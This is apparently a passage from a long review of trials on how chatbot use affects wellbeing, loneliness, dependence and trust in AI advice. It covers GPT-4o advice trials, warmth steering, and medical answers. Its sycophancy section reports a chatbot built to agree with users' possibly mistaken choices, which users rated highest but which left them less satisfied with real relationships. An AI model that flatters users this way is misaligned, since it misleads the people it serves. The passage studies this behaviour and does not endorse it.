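| ONS questions, from the UK's Office for National Statistics | Satisfaction with life, whether what they do is worthwhile, happiness and anxiety | Life in general for the first two, yesterday for the others | Four separate scores, each 0 to 10 |
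| PHQ-9 | How often nine symptoms of depression bothered them | Last two weeks | 0 to 27, higher is worse |
| GAD-7 | How often seven symptoms of anxiety bothered them | Last two weeks | 0 to 21, higher is worse |
| PANAS | How strongly they feel 20 emotions, such as "excited" or "upset" | The researcher chooses, from this moment to the past year | Positive and negative mood, each 10 to 50 |
| ULS-8 | How often eight statements about loneliness and company apply to them | In general | 8 to 32, higher is lonelier |

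Trials that need to save time often use the PHQ-2 and GAD-2. Each contains only the first two questions of the longer version and is scored from 0 to 6.

PANAS can measure momentary affect, meaning how someone feels right now. The ONS satisfaction question measures how they judge their life as a whole, and the PHQ and GAD count symptoms. These can change independently. If an assistant tells the tenant that her letter is excellent, she may feel excited for an hour but rate her satisfaction with life the same as before and still sleep badly because she's short of money. A trial that measured only her mood would count this as a success.

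Even scales that measure similar things don't match closely. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* reports a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9, so they share only about half of their variation.

The WHO-5 covers the previous two weeks, so it is a poor measure of a chat that has just finished. A 20-minute chat can't change those two weeks, though it may change how the person remembers them. The scale is a good measure for a follow-up two weeks later.

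### How much change is meaningful

The WHO-5 has the clearest rules. People score each statement from 0 to 5, and the researcher multiplies the total by four. A result below 50 suggests poor wellbeing, according to *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9*. *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction* puts the threshold for a clinically relevant change at 10 points. Each step on one statement is worth four points, so a clinically relevant change takes at least three steps in total. If the tenant's answers add up to 11 before she gets her deposit back and 14 afterwards, her score rises from 44 to 56, which meets the threshold.

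*Understanding Components of Therapeutic Alliance and Well-Being* counts people as recovered from depressive symptoms when their score crosses a lower cut-off of 28, which is a separate test from the 10-point rule for meaningful improvement. A rise from 12 to 24 meets the 10-point rule but isn't a recovery, because the score is still below 28. A rise from 24 to 32 is a recovery, even though the gain is only 8 points.

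Clinicians commonly treat a change of about 5 points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful. The ONS questions, PANAS and the ULS-8 have no widely accepted threshold, so trials usually report differences in standard deviations.

These thresholds are for individuals, and a group's average can change by much less and still matter. If one person in ten gains 10 points on the WHO-5 and nobody else changes, the average rises by one point. A good trial therefore reports how many people improved or got worse by a meaningful amount, as well as the averages.

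### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomised trial of personal advice from a chatbot. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) analyses results from 2,302 adults, a sample broadly representative of the UK population.

Participants first chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that area, such as whether they often felt lonely or whether their career had stalled. They then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,050 people to discuss a problem in the area they had chosen, and the other 256 or so, the control group, to discuss a hobby or interest.

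The researchers also tested eight versions of the instructions they gave GPT-4o in the advice conversations, combining three choices. The instructions gave either detailed rules on safety and good practice or only a brief reminder. They either required specific, practical advice or allowed more general advice. GPT-4o also either saw or didn't see personal information, such as the participant's demographics and questionnaire answers.

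Participants filled in questionnaires before the talk, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. These included the WHO-5, the ONS questions, the PHQ-2, the GAD-2 and PANAS, along with scales for physical symptoms, social life and feelings about work. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, which paid a higher hourly rate than the first session. Missing answers are a much smaller problem here than in Penda's eight-day calls, which reached far fewer people.

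Luettgau and colleagues combined 90 of the questions into one wellbeing score, using a statistical method that gives more weight to answers that tend to rise and fall together. With a single score, researchers aren't tempted to test a dozen scales and report whichever one changed. But the score accounted for only 27% of the variation in people's answers, so it could miss a change in one part of life, such as less loneliness or a better week at work.

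### Who followed the advice

At follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The hobby group also had advice to follow because GPT-4o often makes suggestions whatever the subject.

The 16-point gap shows that people were more likely to report following advice about a problem than advice about a hobby. It doesn't show that 16% of them changed something in their lives because of GPT-4o, since the two groups received different kinds of advice and the advice group received more. People who said they had followed advice to exercise more may also have been planning to anyway.

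People followed advice on serious matters nearly as readily as advice on trivial ones. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. An LLM grader also rated the stakes of each conversation by how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People with more at stake were no less likely to follow the advice. The researchers find this worrying because they would expect people to be more careful when a mistake could do more harm. But someone might truthfully say they had followed advice to change careers when all they had done in two weeks was update a CV.

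On the day, people said how likely they were to follow the advice, and their answers strongly predicted whether they later said they had. People were also more likely to follow surprising advice, but ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not improve the prediction. An assistant could therefore learn something about whether its advice will be used by asking "Do you plan to do this?" before the chat ends, though the answer would not show whether following the advice helped.

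### What it did for their wellbeing

The follow-up asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the gap was almost identical in the two groups. (It's unclear what people who had followed nothing meant by their answers.)

| | Personal problems | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
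| Followers' lead over non-followers when asked if it made them feel better | 1.00 points | 0.98 points |
| Followers' lead in wellbeing change, straight after the talk | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Followers' lead in wellbeing change, after two to three weeks | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The last two rows use the combined wellbeing score, on which one unit is presumably about one standard deviation. In both groups, followers' wellbeing had improved more than non-followers'. But followers were already ahead straight after the talk, before anyone had had time to follow any advice, so at least part of their lead must come from something else, such as being more hopeful or motivated.

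Comparing everyone in the two groups avoids this problem, because people were assigned to them at random. Straight after the 20-minute talk, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed a hobby (margin of error 0.15 lower to 0.03 lower). This isn't surprising, since discussing a personal problem is less pleasant than discussing a hobby. After two to three weeks, they scored 0.02 lower (margin of error 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

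That is a fairly precise finding of no difference. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a benefit of 0.04 standard deviations would be less than one point, while a change of 10 points counts as meaningful for one person.

Luettgau and colleagues also counted the people whose symptoms got worse. One measure was a rise from below 3 to 3 or more on the PHQ-2 or GAD-2, which suggests possible depression or anxiety. The other was a rise of at least 2 points on either scale. Roughly 6% to 8% of people got worse by these measures, with no sign of a difference between the groups. But the control group had only about 256 people, so its rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and the trial could easily have missed a small increase in harm.

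Giving GPT-4o personal information made a small difference. The share of people who reported following its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher than with the versions that lacked the information. But people who got personalised advice ended up no better off than the control group. The researchers think personal details probably offset some of the negative effect of discussing a problem rather than adding a benefit. They expect larger effects from commercial assistants that remember many past conversations.

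A more recent trial is a reason to be cautious about that expectation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had a summary of the person's survey answers, and some had neither. People's views of how competent, useful and close the AI was changed mainly with repeated use, and less with personalisation. The trial measured people's attitudes to the AI and how much they told it, so it doesn't contradict the small gain in wellbeing.

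### The same trial without its control group

If a company had run this study on its own users without the hobby conversations, it would have found that three-quarters of people followed the advice. Those who did would have been much more likely than others to say it had made them feel better, and their wellbeing would have improved more. With an excellent response rate and validated questionnaires, the company could have announced in good faith that its advice improves people's lives.

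But the results were much the same among the people who had talked about their hobbies. Fewer of them reported following GPT-4o's advice, though more than half still did. Those who followed it gave higher ratings than the others when asked if it had made them feel better, by just as wide a margin, and their wellbeing had also improved more. The questions were sensible and people had had time to act, so asking later and more carefully would not have prevented the mistake, which only the comparison between the two groups revealed.

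A study without controls could also have wrongly suggested harm. If 6% to 8% of about 2,050 people reported more symptoms two weeks after talking to a chatbot, a journalist might write that it had harmed well over a hundred of them. The control group suggests that about as many would have reported more symptoms after talking about gardening, because symptoms rise and fall and short questionnaires are imprecise.

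A company could copy the design cheaply, at least for low-stakes requests. It could offer a random group of willing users a different kind of help, ask everyone the same questions two weeks later, and look only at the difference between the groups. Withholding advice is harder to justify when someone needs it urgently, but comparing two versions of the advice would usually be acceptable.

### What the trial leaves open

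The control group also talked to GPT-4o, about hobbies. This design is a good way to separate the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of chatting with a supportive machine, but it can't show what chatting itself does. If a conversation about hobbies helps people, advice that does equally well also helps them, and the paper's claim that advice "does not improve their well-being" would be too strong. However, both groups' scores were back near their starting level after two to three weeks, so most likely neither conversation had much lasting effect.

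The paper also describes the conversations as temporarily boosting wellbeing. This claim is based on scores from before and after the talk, with no comparison group that answered the questionnaires without chatting. People might feel better after 20 minutes of any pleasant activity, or answer differently because they have seen the questions before. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* repeated the claim and advised readers to find a wise friend or a human therapist, though the trial didn't compare GPT-4o with either.

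The researchers also relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice, and paid participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Two to three weeks is too short for some advice to work, especially advice about careers. And practical help can clearly benefit people without raising their general wellbeing scores, as when a tenant recovers £600 but her WHO-5 score stays the same.

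The trial tested a single conversation with one model in one country. The model was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was already old by the time of the trial. Participants came from the general population, so many probably had few symptoms and little room to improve. People in a crisis, or people who talk to a chatbot every night for months, might respond quite differently.

Participants may also have received safer advice than ordinary users. The researchers trained a small model to flag harmful messages, which GPT-4o had to rewrite before participants saw them. After checking the flagged messages by hand, they found that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. These figures depend on the filter, which learned from the ratings of professionals who often disagreed about how harmful the advice was,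 with agreement (kappa) ranging from 0.11 for mental health to 0.35 for medicine.

### Adding people who don't chat

A later experiment, which shares an author with the trial, included people who got no advice (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*). The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Winners would receive or donate real money. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

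People rated ChatGPT more than 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers on how trustworthy, rational and convincing it was. An LLM grader found that ChatGPT endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The evidence that ChatGPT made no difference compared with no advice is weak, though, and a larger study might find that it made people slightly less generous.

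The amount someone donates doesn't measure their wellbeing, so this doesn't fill the gap in the earlier trial. But it shows the same difference between how good advice seems and what it changes, this time with an outcome that people couldn't exaggerate.

Another option is to compare people who use a chatbot with people who do the same activity alone. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or in an online journal. Daily surveys over the preceding four days recorded how each person was doing. People who used the chatbot ended the programme less committed to their career plans than people who wrote alone. This could mean that the chatbot had undermined good plans, or that it had helped people notice bad ones. A commitment score can't distinguish the two, so researchers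 would have to ask the participants later whether they were glad they had changed their minds.

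## Trials of chatbot use over several weeks

Luettgau and colleagues tested a single 20-minute conversation, but many people talk to an assistant most days. If frequent use makes them lonelier, or leads them to expect everyone to agree with them, the change would probably take weeks to appear. Several research groups have therefore run trials in which people chat repeatedly and fill in questionnaires before and after.

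### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published the results of a large trial in March 2025. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, analysed 981 adults who had agreed to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly chose two things for each person:

- **How they chatted.** They typed, or spoke to a voice with a neutral, professional manner, or spoke to a voice that was more emotionally expressive.
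- **What they chatted about.** They picked their own topics, or got a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or got a non-personal one (such as how history has shaped technology).

Participants rated their loneliness on the ULS-8 and reported how much contact they had with family and friends. Two other questionnaires measured emotional dependence (distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life).

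Over the month, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. The researchers point out that these changes could have come from the holidays or the time of year, since nobody in the trial went without a chatbot. The comparisons between groups are more informative. The table shows the differences in points, adjusted for how long people chatted. The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and the others from 1 to 5.

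| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are small. The standard deviation of loneliness at the start was 0.77, so 0.04 points is about a twentieth of it.

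The adjustment for time also makes the advantage of voice less certain than it looks. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes typing, so someone who typed for six minutes was unusually keen, while someone who spoke to the expressive voice for six minutes was about average. Matching people on time therefore compares keen typists with average voice users, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

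Participants also did not answer the questionnaires on dependence and problematic use until they had been chatting for a week, so any change during that week would have gone unnoticed.

### The heaviest users

People in the trial chatted for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, with a range of 1 minute to almost 28. Those who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, less sociable, more dependent on the chatbot and more prone to problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

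In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) split the participants into tenths by total use. The clear falls in socialising and rises in dependence occurred among the heaviest users. Many warnings about heavy chatbot use are based on this finding.

The same researchers also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. They used an LLM to check more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, such as seeking support or calling the chatbot a friend, and no person read the conversations. They also surveyed about 4,000 people and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months.

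Even among these heavy users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the grader's labels. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and for a few people the labels applied to more than half of their conversations. Most people's habits changed little over the three months, though a small number became more emotional with ChatGPT and others less so. OpenAI knew too little about these people's lives to tell whether the chatbot caused these changes.

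### Why the link with heavy use is only a correlation

In the trial, researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, but participants chose how long to chat. The link between chat time and outcomes is therefore no stronger as evidence of causation than it would be in a survey.

People who had less social contact at the start chatted slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Adjusting for starting scores corrects for some of this, but not for what happened during the month. Suppose one participant in ten goes through a break-up in the second week. These participants chat for 12 minutes a day while everyone else chats for 5, and they end the month one point lower on the socialising scale, as they would have without a chatbot. An analysis of all the participants would find that each extra minute a day went with 0.14 points less socialising, though the chatbot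 had no effect. Adjusting for starting scores wouldn't remove this association, because the people who had break-ups were just like everyone else when the trial began.

The data also fit the possibility that the chatbot did some harm, since someone who talks to it every evening has less time to phone a friend. Both effects could occur in the same person, if loneliness leads them to the chatbot and the chatbot then keeps them at home. But the amount of chatting explained less than 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed, so either effect would account for only a small part of that variation.

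People who began with little social contact tended to gain some by the end of the trial, and people who began with a lot tended to lose some. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean. Someone who fills in the first questionnaire during an unusually lonely week will probably have a better score a month later whatever they do. A company that followed only its loneliest users could easily mistake this improvement for an effect of its chatbot.

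Among ChatGPT's ordinary users, emotional content was roughly 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. The trial, which randomly assigned who used voice, found no clear sign of this difference, and by some measures the typed conversations were more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. Something similar may well be true of people who want long conversations.

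To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would need to vary it at random, for example by setting a daily limit for a randomly chosen half of the heavy users who volunteer.

### A chatbot made friendlier by degrees

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot that acts like a friend is good for people. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose inner workings outsiders can modify. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have had experiences. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal. Participants could have argued the model out of a written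 instruction to be warm, but this method was much harder for them to override.

The researchers made five versions of a chatbot, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned them to 2,028 adults who were representative of the UK population. Participants chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot could use their earlier conversations.

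After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, after a month, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. People gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more at about the same rate. People liked a moderately warm version most throughout.

People's mood was also slightly better after talking to the warm versions, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect faded too. At the end of the month, there was no difference in emotional health, a score that combined depression, anxiety and the WHO-5 (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 and could have been chance. The narrow margins rule out all but a very small benefit from making the chatbot warmer. The trial can't show whether chatting was better than not chatting, because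 the cold versions were also chatbots.

People became more attached to the warm versions. They were sadder when conversations ended, and this increased over the month, even as people in all groups felt less and less understood. When the study ended, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People who had talked to a warm version also said they were more interested in using AI for company in future.

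Kirk and colleagues looked for people whose ratings suggested dependence, meaning that they liked the chatbot less over time but were sadder to leave it. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants, but random drift in ratings would produce it in about 25%, because there were only four possible combinations of rising and falling ratings. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional matters, it was one more for every 11. The measure tracks changes in ratings and doesn't show whether people's lives were harmed.

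The topic mattered slightly more for health than warmth did. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. To find out whether this was harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had chatted only once. Those who discussed emotional matters ended up no different from the people who had chatted once, while those who discussed politics did better. The researchers therefore suspect that emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more useful. This is a weaker comparison because chance didn't decide who chatted once and who chatted for a month. (The paper also gives the benefit of discussing politics as 0.09 with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.25, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.)

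### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a different feature of friendly chatbots, their tendency to agree. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults used one of three versions of GPT-4o or no chatbot. The sycophantic version supported whatever people thought, the neutral version took no side, and the challenging version looked for flaws in their reasoning. Participants with a chatbot each had 12 conversations. The researchers chose topics in which the person might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

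People rated the sycophantic version higher after each conversation. They felt better understood, found the conversation more helpful, were in a better mood and more strongly intended to act on the advice. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

But the benefits that usually come with being understood by another person didn't follow. People who used the sycophantic version felt no better understood by the people around them than those who used the neutral version, and were no more willing to accept that they might be wrong. They were less satisfied with their real-life social contacts (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), though they spent as much time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

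The tenant's sister, for example, might tell her that she did leave a stain on the carpet. If the tenant has just spent 20 minutes with an assistant that agreed with everything she said, her sister may seem less understanding than before. The data are consistent with this. People who used the neutral chatbot felt clearly better understood by other people than by AI, but that gap nearly disappeared among people who used the sycophantic version. A statistical analysis suggests that the smaller gap accounts for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. How understood people felt was not randomly assigned, so this explanation is less certain than the difference itself.

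The difference in satisfaction is a modest 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory rather than as a main test. People without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, and the reported difference is between sycophantic and neutral AI, so it doesn't establish whether agreement lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. The study used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently.

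In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, mainly saying that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was more useful. So letting users choose a chatbot's personality would probably not protect them from too much agreement.

### An app designed to improve wellbeing

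A trial of a chatbot built for wellbeing had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks people how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity, such as journaling, taking a walk or complimenting someone. For six weeks in autumn 2024, 486 students at three US colleges and universities either had the app or were on a waiting list for it. The researchers asked students with the app to use it at least twice a week, and the students used it on about 3.5 days a week.

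By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience improved more. Mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing fell in the waiting-list group but held steady among students with the app. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers think this is because the students weren't a clinical group and used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week.

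The results warrant caution. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes and found significant trends over time in six. That is far more than chance would normally produce if the outcomes were unrelated, but people who feel less lonely usually also feel that they belong, so the six results aren't independent. None of the six trends would be significant under a strict correction for testing so many outcomes.

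The waiting list is a bigger problem, because students with the app knew they were getting something meant to make them happier and those on the list knew they weren't. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that general attention and people's expectations could explain some of the effect. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the people who talked about hobbies were a check on this kind of error.

Two of the researchers who tested the app, including the lead author, work for Flourish Science, the company that makes it, and sit on its board. A third advises the company and owns shares in it. The paper discloses these ties. It is somewhat reassuring that the three researchers who ran recruitment and data collection at the colleges declared no conflict of interest, and that the team registered its plans in advance and reported the outcomes that didn't change. But an independent trial comparing the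 app with another one would be much more convincing.

### Whom people turn to next

Repeated chatting may also change whom people go to for help. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, looked again at the 981 people in the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human, and they could choose both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

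This depended on what they had talked about:

| Topics during the month | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The group with non-personal topics is a useful check, because a general change in attitudes to AI that month should have affected it too. But the groups already differed at the start. With about 330 people in each, chance would produce a gap as large as 31.6% versus 20.2% only about one time in a thousand.

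One explanation is that different people dropped out of each group. The analysis includes fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial. The researchers excluded people who missed too many daily tasks, chatted too little or skipped surveys, as well as 29 who typed when they were supposed to speak. They set these rules in advance, but the rules depend on what people did after being assigned to a group. If people who disliked discussing personal matters with AI were more likely to leave the group that had to do so, those who remained in it would have been fonder of AI from the start. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, which helps but may not remove the problem entirely.

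Their shorter experiments, which had different participants, support the same conclusion. People said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to an AI made even people who had originally wanted a human more likely to choose an AI next time.

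The experiments also give another reason to doubt people's ratings. People rated AI support above human support only if they had asked for an AI. An LLM grader rated the AI equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted it, so people's ratings probably reflected their expectations or hopes as well as the support they received.

Akbulut and colleagues found a related change after only five days. Participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except those whose chatbot had a summary of their survey answers. The researchers suggest that having this summary makes a chatbot seem more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a friend. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

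In that trial, a count of the personal details people revealed in their writing also rose faster over time among those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions. When asked, these people didn't report opening up more than the others did. Users may therefore be unable to tell a company that an assistant has changed how much they disclose.

A preference for AI may benefit someone who has nobody else to talk to, but it may not benefit someone who stops confiding in a good friend. Both would give the same answer on the survey. The trials also recorded only what people said they would do, so they don't show whether people later talked to their friends less.

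### What changed and what it was compared with

| Trial | People and length | Compared with | What changed | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Loneliness and dependence, slightly | Social contact, between voice and text |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Colder versions | Appeal, mood, attachment | Emotional and social health |
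| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Neutral AI, mainly | Feeling understood by AI, satisfaction with social contacts | Time with others, feeling understood by people |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486, six weeks | A waiting list | Positive feelings, loneliness, belonging | Depression, anxiety, stress |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992, five days | The same chatbot without personal information | Comfort asking experts for advice | Closeness to the chatbot |

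Attitudes to the chatbot and feelings during the conversation changed more readily than broad measures of health. This is partly because most participants were reasonably well to begin with and a few weeks is a short time, but the effects on health may also be small.

The clearest gains in wellbeing came from the trial of Flourish, the only one in the table whose main comparison was with people who didn't have a chatbot. Flourish may have worked because it prompts people to do something with someone else, which none of the other chatbots was designed to do. Or its results may look better because it's easy to do better than a waiting list. Researchers could test both explanations by giving one group Flourish, another an ordinary assistant and a third nothing, and asking all three the same questions.

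Ratings after each conversation poorly predicted how people were doing by the end. Users rated the sycophantic chatbot highest but ended up less satisfied, and they rated the warm chatbots more appealing although their health did not improve.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's ratings of how helpful a conversation was matched their health outcomes better than their ratings of how engaging it was. They rated warm and cold versions equally helpful, and their health was the same with both. They rated emotional conversations less helpful than political ones, and their emotional health was slightly worse after the emotional ones. But these are only two comparisons, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful too. Helpfulness ratings may therefore match outcomes for one kind of chatbot but not another, and a company can't know which without measuring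 the outcome at least once.

### People whom an average can hide

None of these trials can show that chatbots are harmless. Suppose warm chatbots made one person in fifty much worse, by a full standard deviation, and had no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, well inside Kirk and colleagues' margin of error of 0.05, so they would still have reported no effect on emotional health.

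Such a small share could still be a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users when Phang and colleagues wrote their paper. If one in a hundred used it for this kind of company and one in fifty of those were harmed, that would be 80,000 people.

Counting the people who get worse, as Luettgau and colleagues did, is more direct but takes a very large trial. If 7% of people would get worse anyway and a chatbot raised this to 9%, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the trials here had that many people in total.

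Researchers can also check whether chatbot use affects some people more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy had a greater effect on people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cachia and colleagues found no reliable differences by background or initial mental health. These checks are less sensitive than the main comparisons because each group is smaller, and they can only find vulnerabilities that the researchers thought to measure.

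The trials may not have included the people most at risk. Most participants had signed up for paid online studies. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants chatted for an average of about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

People who felt worse and stopped answering would also be missing from the results. Researchers could keep phoning people who drop out, as they did in the later trial at Penda when patients didn't answer.

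## Advice that the recipient cannot judge

Some people never learn that the help they got was bad, however long a researcher waits before asking. The developers who misjudged how much time AI had saved them could have found out by timing their work, but a tenant can't check whether her letter got the law right by measuring time or money. People often can't judge the medical, legal or financial advice they get.

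### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which people can inspect before buying, from experience goods, which they can judge only afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never be able to judge.

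*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a broken-down car. After the repair, the owner can see that the car runs, but not whether it needed the new engine or only an adjustment. Good and bad results can also mislead. According to *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a patient feels fine after a surgeon removes a healthy appendix, while a wisdom tooth may start to ache even though the dentist did everything necessary.

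The deposit letter has qualities of all these kinds. The tenant can judge its tone before she sends it, and she will learn whether the landlord pays. But suppose the landlord had also broken a rule that entitled her to compensation on top of her £600, and the assistant never mentioned it. She would get her £600 and recommend the assistant to her friends, unaware that she was owed more. If she went to court and lost, she couldn't tell whether the assistant's argument was weak or whether no argument would have won.

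A made-up example shows how little one person can learn from a result. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people with sore throats, and half of them get sound advice. Within a week, 90% of that half recover, compared with 80% of the other half, because most sore throats clear up anyway. That makes 850 people who recover, and 450 of them, or 53%, had sound advice. Someone who began by thinking there was a 50% chance the advice was sound would therefore have reason to raise that estimate only to 53% after getting better.

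Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The gap could exist because patients who can judge the advice avoid some unnecessary surgery, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

Most of this research concerns experts who cheat for money. An AI assistant usually earns nothing by recommending an unnecessary operation, so that motive is weaker, but a client who can't detect fraud can't detect an honest mistake either.

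### Inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online healthcare platform, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option. Based on these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

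They then recruited 300 members of the public for three experiments of 100 people each. In one, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In another, people rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
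| Found it trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The small differences between those two columns of the table could be due to chance, as could all the differences in the bottom row.

The study probably makes people look a little more gullible than they are. An answer counted as low accuracy if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have been merely incomplete. The doctors on HealthTap also typed hasty replies with spelling mistakes, which may have made people trust them less. Three of the four doctors who judged the AI answers rated AI lower than human doctors when they knew which was which, but six other doctors who didn't know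 found no significant difference in accuracy. So some of the 44% may reflect the doctors' dislike of AI.

GPT-3 is also several generations old. The participants read a single finished answer and imagined being the patient, whereas real users have to describe their own symptoms and decide what to ask.

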